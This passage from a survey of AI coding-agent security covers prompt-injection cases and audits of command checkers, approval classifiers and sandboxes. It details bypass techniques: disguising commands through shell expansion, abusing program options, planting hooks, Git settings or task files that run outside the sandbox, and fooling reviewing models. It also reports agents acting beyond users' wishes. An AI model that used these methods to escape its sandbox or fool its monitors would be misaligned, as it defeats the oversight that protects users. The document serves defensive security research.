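Human developers already hold all this access, and they make mistakes too. A developer can fall for a phishing email or install a malicious package, which then runs under the full account without any help from a language model. Pirch and colleagues compare a model steered by an attacker to a phished user. They argue that an agent has to stay secure even with such a model, just as an operating system should stay secure whatever its users do. Hegelich and colleagues consider many serious failures in agent harnesses to be old software flaws that agents merely speed up. People can't be relied on to catch dangerous commands either, since many testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a clearly dangerous one.

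Coding agents add to the danger of ambient authority, although the objection is right that the danger existed long before them. A developer would never see the prankster's hidden sentence, but an agent can read it and act on it within seconds. Developers also differ from one another, but thousands of them may use the same model, so an attacker who finds wording that works on one machine can try it on all the others. The risk from the agent's sessions also adds to the risk from whatever the developer does personally.

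This suggests that an agent should have less access than its user, even when it writes better code. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) separates competence from authority for this reason. A good record at finishing tasks is evidence that an agent will use its access effectively, but only weak evidence that it will resist injection.

### What a perfect boundary would change

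*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) argues that a successful injection achieves nothing if the system around the model blocks the action. In the risk formula, b is then zero, so the risk is zero no matter how often attackers try or how easily the model can be injected. This is a good reason to work on boundaries, especially since nobody knows how to reduce c to zero.

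Zhang and Zhang prove a version of this claim. Let B be the set of effects that the user has permitted at most, and P the part of B that is currently active. For an action a, let Req(a) be the effects that the monitor checks before allowing it, and Eff(a) the effects it really has. Then

Eff(a) ⊆ Req(a) ⊆ P ⊆ B

where ⊆ means "is contained in". If this holds for every action, nothing the agent does can exceed what the user permitted, whatever an attacker has told it. The proof assumes that every protected effect passes through the monitor and that the agent cannot tamper with it.

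The first link in the chain is the hardest to guarantee. In the editor example, the sandbox checked a change to one file in the workspace, but that change also caused a program to run outside the sandbox. A monitor that ignores reach underestimates the effects of what it approves, so the theorem no longer applies.

Even if the sandbox boundary is perfect, an attacker can still use everything inside it. Zhang and Zhang say that their theorem does not show that an action serves the user's intent. Bouras and colleagues describe a case much like the failing login test, in which a poisoned test prints what looks like an official notice that a signing key has changed, with an instruction to replace the key in the login code. The attacker supplied the new key and can forge logins once the change is committed. Editing that code is part of the agent's job, so a sandbox around the workspace allows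 it. The harness built by Bouras and colleagues can block the edit by giving the right to run tests and the right to change code to different agents. But it cannot stop an injection from misusing permissions that the agent reading it needs for its own work.

A perfectly enforced boundary would greatly reduce the harm from injection but not eliminate it. The attacker could no longer take the developer's token or touch other projects, but could still corrupt the project the agent is working on. That damage hardly matters in a throwaway experiment, though corrupting a bank's login code may be all the attacker wanted.

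## Product audits: checks on the text of commands

Many coding agents examine a command's text to decide whether it may run. Security researchers audit these checks by looking for commands that pass and then do something the vendor meant to stop. An audit can show that a flaw exists and that other people can reproduce it, but not how often attackers use it, because the auditors attack their own machines. Many auditors also sell defences against the problems they report, so their headline counts deserve more scepticism than the individual flaws, which the agent's vendor can test.

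### The same flaw in many products

Ashkenazi and Tsukerman, researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks, presented the broadest audit in *Bad Vibes*, a talk at the Black Hat Asia conference in 2026. Their tables name 22 products. They said they sent vendors more than 81 reports and then stopped counting. The reports led to 18 CVEs (entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities) and about $50,000 in rewards from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Cursor.

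| Kind of flaw | Reports | CVEs |
|---|---|---|
| Command injection: a command passes the check and runs something else | 26 | 7 |
| Access to protected files | 43 | 9 |
| Sandbox escape | 13 | 1 |

(The rows add up to 82 reports and 17 CVEs, slightly off the speakers' own totals.)

CVE counts are a poor guide to which product is safest. Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, received four reports of command injection but no CVE, while the much smaller Roo Code received two reports and one CVE. According to Ashkenazi and Tsukerman, most large vendors fixed the flaws quickly but were slow to assign CVEs, and a short list of CVEs probably does not mean an agent has few flaws.

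The audit also assumes that an attacker has already steered the model. In the risk formula from the previous section, it covers b, the chance that the boundary fails, but not how often the model complies. Some vendors therefore did not accept that the flaws were severe. Their objection is a fair reason not to treat the 81 reports as 81 likely break-ins, but a weaker reason to leave the flaws unfixed, because the check exists for the times when the model does comply.

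The 26 command injections, spread over 16 products, mostly occur because the harness and the shell have different ways of working out which programs a line of text will start. Google's Gemini CLI is an example of how hard this is to fix. On Windows, it used a parser for PowerShell, one of the Windows shells, to split a line into separate commands, which it then compared with the allowlist. But because of a bug, it always ran the line in an older shell and compared only the beginning of the text, so anything joined to the end of an allowed command also ran.

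After Google's initial fix, the parser found both commands. But PowerShell is also a full programming language, and the parser did not count calls to its built-in functions as commands, so Ashkenazi and Tsukerman could still start a program that the check did not examine. Google has since deprecated Gemini CLI, according to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026).

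### Text that the shell rewrites after the check

Shells rewrite commands before running them, a process called expansion. If a developer types `ls *.txt`, the shell replaces `*.txt` with the names of the text files in the folder, and the program `ls` receives only those names. The shell also removes quotation marks, replaces variables with their values, and can run one command inside another and insert the output. A harness that compares the original text with a list of dangerous patterns is therefore not checking the command that will run.

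In *GuardFall* (2026), a study for Adversa, a company that sells AI security, Ben Simon examined eleven popular open-source agents and found ten exploitable. Where an agent had a checker, he fed the checker disguised versions of commands it was supposed to stop. He then ran the complete agents with Claude Sonnet 4.6, hid instructions in documentation, build files and MCP servers, and looked at whether a marker file on the machine had changed.

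The disguises fall into five classes. The one agent that withstood most of them, Continue, has a separate repair for each.

| What the checker assumes | Why that fails | Continue's repair |
|---|---|---|
| The program's name appears in the text as written | The shell removes quotation marks inside a word | Split the line into words the way the shell does |
| Spaces separate the words | A variable can expand to a space | Ask the user whenever a variable appears |
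| The first word names the program | The shell can compute that word by running another command | Judge the inner command too, and keep the stricter verdict |
| Each program in a chain can be judged alone | Harmless programs can decode hidden text and pass it to a shell | Ask whenever a chain ends in a shell or interpreter |
| Only well-known destructive programs do damage | Ordinary programs can delete or overwrite files | Refuse a fixed list of destructive patterns |

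Checkers that matched patterns against the raw text let through almost every test command, 22 of 23 in Goose and all 16 in opencode. Cline and Roo Code, which split the line into words first, let through 2 of 13 and 4 of 18 respectively. The test sets differed between agents, so small differences mean little, but the choice of tests can't explain a gap this large.

Ben Simon exploited ten of the eleven products, but he points out that the ten had different defenses. Only five checked the text of commands. Three others had no such check and relied on the user's approval. The remaining two ran commands in a container by default, and he could exploit them only after switching to a documented mode that turns the container off.

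An attack also needed the model to issue the command and the harness to run it without asking for approval. Sonnet 4.6 refused direct requests to delete files but treated the same deletion as routine when it appeared in a build file. In one test on Cline, the model recognised an injection and responded with a harmless search, but it issued the deletion when the same request was worded as an official directive. Automated build systems usually run commands without asking, because nobody is there to approve them.

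### Harmless programs with dangerous options

A harness can avoid expansion by starting programs without a shell. In October 2025, the security firm Trail of Bits described agents that did this and were still exploitable. The firm's *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents* covers three popular products, which it does not name because the vendors had not finished fixing them. All three let certain programs run without approval because those programs seemed safe, and each product could be exploited with a single prompt.

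One agent could run a project's unit tests freely. The test program had an option for choosing another program to run the tests, and the harness did not check options, so the agent could use the test command to run any program.

Another, more careful vendor blocked the best-known options for starting programs and required approval for the agent to create a file. But it overlooked two options. One saves the output of `git show`, a command that normally displays a past change, to a file. The other makes a text-search program run a helper program on the files it searches. Together, these options let the agent create a file and run it without approval for either step.

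The third agent could not choose commands. It filled in a search form, and the harness built a command from what the agent entered. When the search text looked like a command-line option, the search program treated it as one and ran a script.

These cases differ from the disguises in GuardFall because the harness correctly identified which program would start but lacked a description of what each program can do. Such a description would be long, because common developer tools have hundreds of options between them and new versions can add more.

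### How many denylists have gaps

The audits so far cover vendors' checks, but users also write their own. Chen and Lin (*One Goal, Many Commands*, 2026) collected 1,709 user-written denylists from GitHub projects. The lists contained 13,332 rules for Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode.

To decide whether a list has a gap, they inferred from its rules what its author was trying to prevent. If a list blocked at least one command that reads a certain file, they assumed that its author wanted to stop the agent from reading that file. The list is fragile if it doesn't block some other command that can read the same file.

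The study's tool, ShellSieve, has a language model propose commands for seven operations: reading, writing, creating, deleting and copying files, and changing their permissions or owner. It then runs each command in a sandbox on files with known contents, checks the result, and keeps only the commands that worked. The study took three hours and $25 of model use. Depending on the operation, 69.0% to 98.6% of the lists meant to block it omitted at least one command that could perform it.

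The true figures may be higher, since a model will not produce every possible command. The inference about authors is more open to question, because a developer who blocks the usual command for deleting files may only want to prevent accidents, and the list can do that well even if an attacker could bypass it. Nearly all the lists also came from little-known projects, and only 11 came from repositories with at least 1,000 stars. Those 11 failed less often for several operations, though the lowest failure rate in any group was still above 44%.

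A command that gets past a denylist does not always run, because it normally goes on to the user or a classifier. Chen and Lin answer that users approve almost everything, which is a good argument when a person decides but a weaker one when a classifier does.

To fully block file reads, a denylist's author would have to add an average of 217 commands by hand. Blocking changes to file permissions would take an average of three, so a short denylist can cover a narrow operation.

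The lists tended to miss obscure commands and commands with several uses. A typical multi-purpose command got past 664 lists, compared with 281 for a command with one use. Some list writers probably left out multi-purpose commands on purpose, because the agent needs them for ordinary work. Hidden features explain little of the pattern, since a command was much more likely to be a bypass if a popular guide included the operation among the command's common uses.

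Anthropic's engineers left the same kind of gap. Auto mode ignores broad allow rules for interpreters and shells, but Chen and Lin found that its list of ignored rules omitted a text-processing tool that can start a shell and is present on every Unix-like system. An attacker could use the gap only on a machine whose owner had allowed that tool. Anthropic had already conceded that any such list would be incomplete.

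There is little to compare these results with. Rashidi surveyed the research on execution security for coding agents and found only two papers that examine whether the policies in use work, one of which is ShellSieve.

### Settings that change what a command does

Sometimes the text of a command is exactly what the user approved, but its effect has changed. Cursor had a flaw of this kind, CVE-2026-22708, in the mode that runs allowlisted commands automatically. Some shell built-in commands ran without approval even though they were not on the list. They could change environment variables, which many programs use to decide which files to load or which helpers to start. An attacker could have the agent change a variable and then run an approved program, making that program do something the user had not agreed to. Cursor fixed the flaw in version 2.3.

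A project's own files can have the same effect. Ben Simon set up a pull request that changed a build file, and let an agent called Plandex run the project's usual test command. The command was ordinary, but with the changed build file it would delete the machine's cloud credentials. In another agent, Aider, a settings file in the repository could turn on automatic testing and specify the test command. After the user approved an edit, Aider would run the attacker's command as its test.

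A list of approved commands cannot separate safe uses of a command from harmful ones, because the difference depends on the files and settings the command will use and on what the user wanted. A reviewer has to consider these, and vendors now mostly give that job to a second model.

### Models that approve commands

Anthropic instructs its classifier to judge an action by its real effect instead of its wording. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier evaluates what the script does, and it treats a chain of commands as one action. The classifier first runs a quick yes-or-no check that blocks uncertain cases. Anything flagged goes to a slower check, in which the model reasons before deciding.

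The slower check removes most false alarms but also lets through more unauthorised actions. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, it cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. But on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, the share that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it.

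Anthropic later had Apollo Research, an AI safety company, insert synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, and the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic reports that, among attacks it had never received, the stronger version caught about half of those the earlier version had missed and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

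Codex's reviewer has less to check, because most commands run inside the sandbox and never reach it. Trębacz and colleagues report that of a typical 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 9,280 run in the sandbox and 720 go to the reviewer, which refuses seven. Codex finds a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stops to ask the user after the other three.

| Reviewer | Test material | Dangerous actions missed |
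|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 52 real actions beyond the user's wishes | 17% |
| Claude Code | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| Claude Code | The dangerous commands shown to human testers | 11% |
| Claude Code | Apollo's synthetic attacks, after strengthening | 7% |
| Codex | Synthetic actions beyond the user's wishes | 9.7% |
| Codex | Synthetic injections that run code, steal secrets or upload data | 0.7% |

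The rows can't be used to rank the two products because each vendor chose its own test material, and that choice greatly affects the results. Codex's miss rate on injections rises from 0.7% to 9.8% when the test includes deletions and tampering with data, although OpenAI considers most of the additional misses too minor to block.

An outside test of Claude Code's auto mode gave a far worse result. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an experiment in which auto mode let through 115 of 142 actions (81%) that exceeded the agent's permission and blocked about 20% of permitted ones. The testers had placed permitted and forbidden targets next to each other to make the limits of the user's request hard to judge. Some of the actions never reached the classifier, because auto mode allows edits inside the project without review. Even among the kinds of actions it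 does review, the classifier missed 70% of the unpermitted ones. These figures describe hard cases rather than normal use, but they fit Anthropic's own finding that the classifier has trouble identifying what a user has agreed to.

### Attacks on the approving model

None of these percentages measures how a reviewer would perform against someone who builds an attack for it and keeps improving that attack. Two demonstrations in the summer of 2026 used attacks of this kind.

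In July, Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, got two coding agents to run a malicious program during a security test. The institute's *Exploit Brief* describes how they added a few files to a copy of geopy, a Python library for looking up map coordinates, and asked Claude Code and Codex to test the library's security. The documentation recommended a script as a routine security check. The script started the malicious program, which other files made to look like a normal part of the project. Both agents ran the script without asking the user, Claude Code in auto mode and Codex with its reviewing agent turned on.

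The researchers wrote the attack for Sonnet 4.6, but the same files also worked on GPT-5.5 and two newer Claude models, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 sometimes recognised that the program was not part of the original library, and Opus 4.8 sometimes recognised that it differed from its supposed source code, but both still ran it.

The design of Claude Code's classifier probably helps explain the result. The classifier can take account of a script that the agent wrote, but it does not receive what the agent has read, so it gets only the name, in a command, of a script that came with the library. The user had also asked for security testing, so running such a script looked like part of the job.

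The AI Now Institute reports that its demonstration succeeded repeatedly but gives no success rate, and it did not try to break out of a sandbox. The Hacker News' *Top AI Agents Built to Catch Malicious Code Can Be Tricked* (2026) points out that, at the time, users had to turn on either approval mode themselves. This is no longer true of Claude Code.

In PromptArmor's *agentic auto review approves malware*, an attack got past Codex's sandbox. The attacker hid an instruction in a GitHub issue, in a comment that the page does not display. Codex asked to install a package outside the sandbox, the reviewing agent approved, and the package ran its own code with the user's full permissions. Installing packages is a normal part of programming, so a reviewer that refused every such request would be little use.

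In August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger attacked the newest setup, as he describes in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (published as wunderwuzzi, 2026). The user asked only for a summary of a web page. The page led Claude to an archive of encoded records and a program for decoding them. Claude refused to run the program and wrote its own decoder. But when the decoder tried to load a standard Python component, it instead loaded a file of the same name from the archive, and that file contained the attacker's code. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports that he tried three variants five times each, with success rates of 60% to 80%.

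This is compatible with the test by Trajectory Labs, in which no injection succeeded against Claude in auto mode. That test used a fixed set of attacks tuned against an older model, while wunderwuzzi designed a single chain of reasonable-looking steps for the current model. Fifteen runs are too few for a precise rate, but they show that a determined attacker can still succeed when every attack in a fixed set has failed. Willison (2026) adds that in a few runs auto mode prevented Claude from stopping the harmful code once it had started.

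The vendors do not treat results like these as vulnerabilities. The AI Now demonstration fell outside the disclosure policies of Anthropic and OpenAI, and neither company had answered a request for comment when ITPro published *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity*. Anthropic told Rehberger that auto mode was working as designed and, by his paraphrase, called it a convenience backed by a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee. Trębacz and colleagues likewise say that Codex's reviewer guarantees nothing and that their own testers had misled it into approving commands.

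That position is consistent, since no patch can make a classifier error-free. But it fits poorly with making auto mode the default in a product whose sandbox is off.

The AI Now Institute advises organisations with safety-critical operations to keep untrusted material away from any agent that can run code. Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI objects to its wider suggestion that the attack undermines the use of AI for defence. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, he blames setups in which one process combines untrusted data, command execution and access to sensitive systems, with only a classifier as a safeguard. His diagnosis fits the evidence better, because an attacker would have gained much less if the agent had reviewed the library on a machine with nothing worth stealing.

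### How far the repairs go

Parsing a whole command properly helps. In Ben Simon's tests, Continue's checker let none of 21 disguised commands run without permission, and he estimates that an experienced engineer could copy the design in two days. The checker can still miss a command nested inside quotation marks, and its rules don't cover every dangerous option of every ordinary program.

It also prompts the user often, even when a command only mentions the home folder through a variable or passes text to Python. Continue's command-line version therefore has an automatic mode, which runs commands that would otherwise need the user's approval. In the editor, Continue blocked or asked about all 24 attacks he tried. In the automatic mode, 18 ran or would have run, because only outright refusals still stopped a command. The parser had classified the commands correctly, but the harness no longer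 acted on most of its results. People often approve dangerous commands when asked, so the editor's prompts also protect users less than the count of 24 suggests.

To guard against malicious command options, Trail of Bits recommends giving the agent a separate tool for each task and having the harness build the command. The harness can then insert a standard marker that tells the program to treat everything after it as plain data. This would have stopped the attack through the search form. It doesn't help when an agent writes its own shell commands, because the model also chooses the options. The harness would then have to list the permitted options for each program and refuse all others, which is practical for a few search tools but not for everything a developer installs.

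Parsing can't catch dangerous settings, because a parser examines only the command. A harness could start each approved program with a fixed set of variables and ignore settings that come with a repository. But it would still have to run the project's tests, and whoever controls the project's files decides what the tests do.

The auditors disagree about what to do instead. Trail of Bits says lists of safe commands are fundamentally flawed without a sandbox, and Ashkenazi and Tsukerman advise running agents in a container or virtual machine. Ben Simon objects that a container protects little when the valuable files are already inside it, and that users turn it off. He is right on both points, but users can also turn off a check on command text, as Continue's automatic mode shows.

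The text check still matters when a product has a sandbox. Many products run allowlisted commands outside the sandbox, assuming that the user has already judged them safe. Ashkenazi and Tsukerman found that in most cases a flaw in the check was therefore also a sandbox escape. An attacker who can pass off a command as an approved one does not have to break the sandbox, because the harness runs the command outside it.

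## Product audits: files written inside the sandbox and run outside it

A steered agent can get a program to run on the host without disguising any command. It can write a file that the sandbox permits, and a trusted program outside the sandbox may later run that file or apply the settings in it, as in the earlier example of the editor and its task file.

In *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026) report seven flaws they found over several months in Cursor, Codex and two Google products, Gemini CLI and the code editor Antigravity. Four depend on files written inside the sandbox and run outside it. The others involve a command that looked read-only but wasn't, a connection to Docker (a program that manages containers), and a Mac sandbox profile that allowed everything it did not forbid. The researchers work for Pillar Security, which sells a product that records when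 a host program runs something an agent wrote. But the flaws themselves are not in doubt, because Cursor fixed its three file-based flaws and Google classified the Antigravity reports as valid vulnerabilities.

### How a permitted file becomes a command

Cohen and colleagues divide an agent's boundary into three layers. Direct execution covers the programs the agent can start, workspace writes cover the files it can create or change, and host trust covers what programs outside the sandbox later do with those files.

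In the login test example, running `npm test` is direct execution, editing the login code is a workspace write, and the editor that runs the task file belongs to host trust. The editor's extensions also belong to host trust. One may use Git to find changed files, and another may check which version of the programming language the project uses.

Editors worked this way long before coding agents existed. This was reasonable when developers and their colleagues wrote the project's settings and reviewed each other's changes. But an agent may write the same settings because of an instruction it read on a web page, and the file will look just like one a developer wrote.

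### Four files that host programs trusted

| File | Product | Program that trusted it | When it acted | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python interpreter | Cursor | Python extension | When the workspace opened or a new environment appeared | Fixed |
| Git settings | Cursor | Git extension | When it detected a new repository | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
| Agent hooks | Cursor | Hook engine | At the end of the agent's turn | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
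| Editor task file | Antigravity | Task runner | When the user next opened the project | Google lowered the severity |

**Python environments.** A Python project often has a virtual environment, a folder with its own interpreter (the program that runs Python code) and the packages the project needs. Cursor comes with an extension that finds these environments and runs each interpreter to learn its version. Lisichkin (2026) found in *The sandbox let me edit a venv, and something else ran it* that the sandbox let the agent replace the interpreter, and that the extension then ran the replacement outside the sandbox.

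Making the usual environment folders read-only would not have solved the problem because, as Commey noted, editors do not rely on the folder's name. Lisichkin put fake interpreters in folders whose names suggested cached data and build output, and both recorded that Cursor's unsandboxed extension process had started them. Lisichkin recommends either turning off the automatic search or stopping sandboxed programs from changing the files that make up an environment. The second option would interfere with ordinary work, since an agent on a Python project often has to create an environment before it can run anything.

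**Git metadata.** Git's settings can name programs for Git to start, so Cursor's sandbox blocked writes to the settings file at its usual path. But Cohen (2026) points out in *Git directories do not have to be called .git* that a repository can keep its settings in a folder with a different name. The agent could create such a repository with settings that named a helper program. When Cursor's Git extension detected the new repository and ran a routine check on it, Git started the helper on the host. Cohen had the helper open the Mac's calculator. Sandboxed commands had failed to do this in earlier tests, so the helper must have run outside the sandbox.

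Cohen attributes the flaw to Cursor "protecting a filename instead of the thing the filename represented". To fix this, the sandbox could follow Git's own rules for locating the settings and protect whatever they lead to. Alternatively, the extension could switch off helper programs while it inspects a repository, and ask the user before trusting one that appeared during an agent session. Changing the extension is probably more reliable, because it works even if the sandbox's designers overlooked a place where Git can keep settings.

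**Agent hooks.** Cursor can read hooks in Claude Code's format, so teams can use the same automation in both products. *The hook was already in the workspace* (Cohen, 2026) reports that the agent could write such a hook into the workspace, and that Cursor would run it on the host when the agent finished its turn, without asking the user to approve the command. The flaw, CVE-2026-48124, has a severity score of 8.5 out of 10. According to *CVE-2026-48124 Detail* in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), a malicious workspace could also already contain the hook.

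Cohen blames the compatibility feature, because developers can easily protect a product's own settings and forget that the product also applies another product's settings. Cohen suggests two fixes. The simpler one is an approval prompt that shows both the command and the file it came from. The stronger one is to run hooks in the same sandbox as the agent's other commands, but hooks that need access to the host would then stop working.

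Plaskett printed Cursor's list of protected workspace files in May 2026, and by then it included Claude Code's settings. The list exempted rules and skills, which are written instructions the agent reads in later sessions. A steered agent could therefore still leave instructions for the next session, but the next agent would follow them inside the sandbox.

**Editor tasks.** Google based Antigravity on Microsoft's editor VS Code, which can run a task automatically when someone opens a folder. In Antigravity's Secure Mode, the agent's file tools refuse to write outside the workspace. *A time bomb in .vscode* (Lisichkin, 2026) reports that they also blocked writes to Git's folder and several sensitive files in the editor's settings folder, but not to the file that defines tasks. The agent could therefore write an automatic task and change the setting that would have made the editor ask before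 running it. The editor ran the task with the user's full permissions once the user restarted Antigravity and reopened the project, perhaps long after the session in which the agent wrote the file.

Adding the task file to the list would stop this attack, but Lisichkin expects researchers would soon find another file that the editor runs automatically. An allowlist of files the agent may write would be safer, but it would interrupt a lot of ordinary work. Lisichkin would prefer that the editor stop automatically running settings that an agent wrote.

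The editor would then need to identify who wrote each file, and Cohen and colleagues recommend recording whether a file came from the user, the repository or the agent. This is difficult because an agent can write a file through a script, and a colleague who later downloads the project through Git gets the file without any record of its origin.

Cohen and Lisichkin mostly typed their instructions directly into the agent, so their tests, like the audits of command checks, do not show how often the agent would follow instructions in hidden text.

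### One file under several names

Moving Git's settings to a different folder bypassed their protection. A file can also have more than one name without being moved, which caused many of the 43 reports about protected files in Ashkenazi and Tsukerman's audit. The reports covered 15 products, with eight reports for Cursor and six each for Claude Code and Codex. Some of the protected files control the agent. For example, a list of MCP servers includes the command that starts each server, and a permissions file can allow the agent to run any command.

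The simplest checks compare the path the agent requests with a list of protected paths. They can fail when the capitalization differs, because macOS and Windows normally treat both spellings as the same file. Windows can also keep a shortened version of a long filename for compatibility with MS-DOS, and it accepts an extended form of a filename that refers to the same contents. A check that doesn't cover all these forms can allow a write to a protected file under an alternative name.

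Some checks protected a file but not the folder containing it. On Macs, several sandboxes blocked writes to a protected settings file but let the agent rename folders. The agent could write its own version of the file in an unprotected folder, then rename that folder to the protected name. Ashkenazi and Tsukerman found a similar gap in Claude Code's checks on commands that move files.

Symbolic links cause a different problem. A symbolic link is a small file that points to another path, and programs that open the link usually get the file at that path. Sandboxed commands could create a link to a place outside the workspace but could not write through it. The harness's own file tools could not create links but could write through existing ones, so an agent could write outside the workspace by creating a link with a command and then writing through it with a file tool. Ashkenazi and Tsukerman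 note that following links was not a security problem before sandboxes, since a command could then write to the destination directly.

Vendors added checks on where a link leads, but these checks also had gaps. The link can change between the check and the write. If the destination did not exist yet, most agents checked the path as written instead of resolving the link, so an attacker could create new files elsewhere on the machine. In Claude Code, a link could also make the sandbox's rule for the temporary folder cover the whole disk.

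Plaskett lists five Cursor advisories about overwriting protected files, two of which concern how Windows interprets paths. Fixing the handling of one path spelling at a time evidently takes many patches. A more dependable check opens the file first, uses the operating system to identify which file was opened, and then writes only to that file. This handles aliases and changing links, but it would not have helped with the Python environments. The interpreter there was a new file, not marked as protected, and it became dangerous only because of what the extension did with it.

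### Settings that take effect before the user trusts the folder

A stranger's repository can also come with dangerous settings. Many editors and agents therefore ask whether the user trusts a new folder, and they are supposed to ignore its settings until the user says yes. According to Plaskett, vendors consider it a vulnerability if an attacker's code runs before the user answers, but they consider harmful settings in a folder the user has accepted to be the user's risk.

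Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026), in *Caught in the Hook*, disclosed flaws in how Claude Code handled hooks, MCP servers and environment variables that came with a project. CVE-2025-59536 let a project run its own code before the user had accepted the trust dialog. CVE-2026-21852 let a project send out the user's Anthropic API key, the secret that identifies a paying account, before the user had confirmed trust. According to Rashidi, Anthropic fixed the first in version 1.0.111 and the second in version 2.0.65.

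The stolen key could run up charges, and Check Point, the security company where Donenfeld and Vanunu work, warns that in a shared workspace it could also expose or delete colleagues' files. Official ratings of the flaw's severity differ. Rashidi found a score of 7.5 out of 10 in the US vulnerability database, while ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerabilities in Claude Code Could Enable Remote Code Execution* (2026) gives it 5.3.

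None of this required fooling a model, so even a model that resisted every injection would have offered no protection. The same is true of a group of flaws on Windows, where a program that looks up a tool by name alone may run a file of that name from the current folder instead of the real tool. Claude Code versions earlier than 2.1.90 looked up a Windows system tool this way before showing the trust dialog, so a repository could supply a fake. Cursor had a similar flaw with Git. It ran any git.exe in a repository's top folder as soon as the user opened the folder, and The Hacker News (2026) reports that it ran the file repeatedly while the project stayed open.

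Blake (2026), in *Hackers can get Claude Code, Cursor and other AI agents to hack*, describes a related finding from September 2026 by the firm Manifold Security. Many command-line agents run routine Git checks when they start, and an attacker could use those checks to run code with the user's permissions. If an agent runs the checks before asking whether the user trusts the folder, the attacker's code could already have run by the time the user answers.

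### Who is responsible for a trusted folder

The security firm Mindgard reported the git.exe flaw to Cursor in December 2025. HackerOne, which handles Cursor's bug reports, reproduced the flaw, but Cursor had still not fixed it when Mindgard published the details on 14 July 2026. The next day, Cursor said in *Addressing the recent Mindgard report* (2026) that the flaw was out of scope for its bug bounty, which pays researchers for reports. Cursor cited a "shared responsibility model", under which customers decide which repositories, tools and outside content to bring into the product. It also admitted it had been slow to answer Mindgard.

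There is a good argument for drawing the line there. Developers usually open a project to build and run it, and its test suite can already do whatever their account allows. If every harmful repository counted as a flaw in the editor, vendors would be responsible for code that they did not write and that the user chose to run. A bounty programme also needs limits, and Mindgard itself accepts that a vendor may set them. Cursor added that the flaw affected only Windows and required a file with one exact name, and that companies could turn on its Workspace Trust feature for all their staff.

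Mindgard's *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?* (2026) replies that users can share responsibility only for decisions they can see. Developers open unfamiliar repositories every day to inspect them and do not expect this to run anything. Workspace Trust is off by default in Cursor, and its restricted mode turns off the AI features people use Cursor for. Mindgard also points to earlier flaws of this kind in Git's own tools, which their developers fixed by making the tools look for Git only in trusted places.

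Vendors also disagreed with one another. According to The Hacker News, another security firm, Cymulate, reported the same weakness in four products. GitHub paid a bounty but rated the flaw as low severity, and Google accepted the report without releasing a patch. Cursor and OpenAI closed the reports they received. OpenAI reasoned that an attacker who can replace Git already has access to the system, but in Cymulate's scenario the fake Git program arrives with a cloned repository.

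Mindgard has the stronger case on the git.exe flaw. *CVE-2026-63093* (2026), a record from Spain's cybersecurity agency INCIBE, rates the flaw as high severity, and Cursor changed the product in August after all. From version 3.13.25, the editor finds Git itself and rejects any copy inside the open folder. Ordinary users lose nothing from this change, so there was little reason to leave the risk with them.

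The dispute over Antigravity is harder to settle, because there the user has usually said that the folder is trustworthy. Google told Pillar that the two findings were difficult to exploit, since they require social engineering or a user who trusts a repository with hidden instructions. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that Google lowered their severity and did not patch them. Google's reasoning has some force, because the hidden text has to reach the agent, the model has to follow it, and in the case of the task file the user also has to reopen the project. A severity rating ought to take these conditions into account, and Pillar gives no success rate to show that they are easy to meet. Willison (2025) noted that Google had already listed data theft and code execution through prompt injection among Antigravity's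 known issues and said it was working on them.

Pillar answers that these conditions are met on a normal working day. Agents routinely read bug reports, documentation, logs and the code of other people's packages, and an attacker can put text in any of them. That text can reach the agent even if the user never trusts a malicious repository. A developer may open a colleague's project, reasonably confirm in the trust dialog that they trust its authors, and then ask the agent to look something up on a page that a stranger controls.

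Mindgard's *Forced Descent* (2025) found that Antigravity's agent never finishes loading unless the user trusts the folder. Everyone who wants to use the product therefore has to accept that dialog, so accepting it is little evidence that the user considers the folder safe. Mindgard also showed that instructions in one trusted project could lead the agent to change a settings file outside the workspace. Antigravity then ran the attacker's command every time it started, whichever project was open. Neither reinstalling the program nor using the strictest settings stopped this. Google first closed the report as intended behaviour, then reopened it within days and passed it to the product team.

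Google may well be right that any one developer is unlikely to suffer such an attack. That is a reason to rate the flaws as less severe, but it doesn't make them the user's responsibility. Someone who trusts a folder accepts the files already in it, and can hardly have accepted a task file that the agent writes an hour later. Google also offers Secure Mode to contain an agent that has gone wrong. Amazon was stricter about a very similar flaw in its agent Kiro, where a task file written by the agent could run when the user opened the folder. According to The Hacker News, Amazon issued a CVE, credited Cymulate and released a fix.

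## Product audits: isolation layers, local services and network filters

A sandbox can also fail even when no other program runs the agent's files. Its rules may allow too much, or it may leave the agent connected to something with more access than the agent has. Audits published in 2026 found both problems, in process sandboxes, virtual machines and network filters.

### Sandbox rules that allowed too much

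Google wrote Antigravity's Seatbelt profile as a denylist, which permits everything except what seems dangerous. Developers can instead write a profile that denies everything except what the program needs. Lisichkin (2026), in *Escaping Antigravity's Allow-Default Seatbelt*, found that Google's list left open a way to start a program outside the sandbox.

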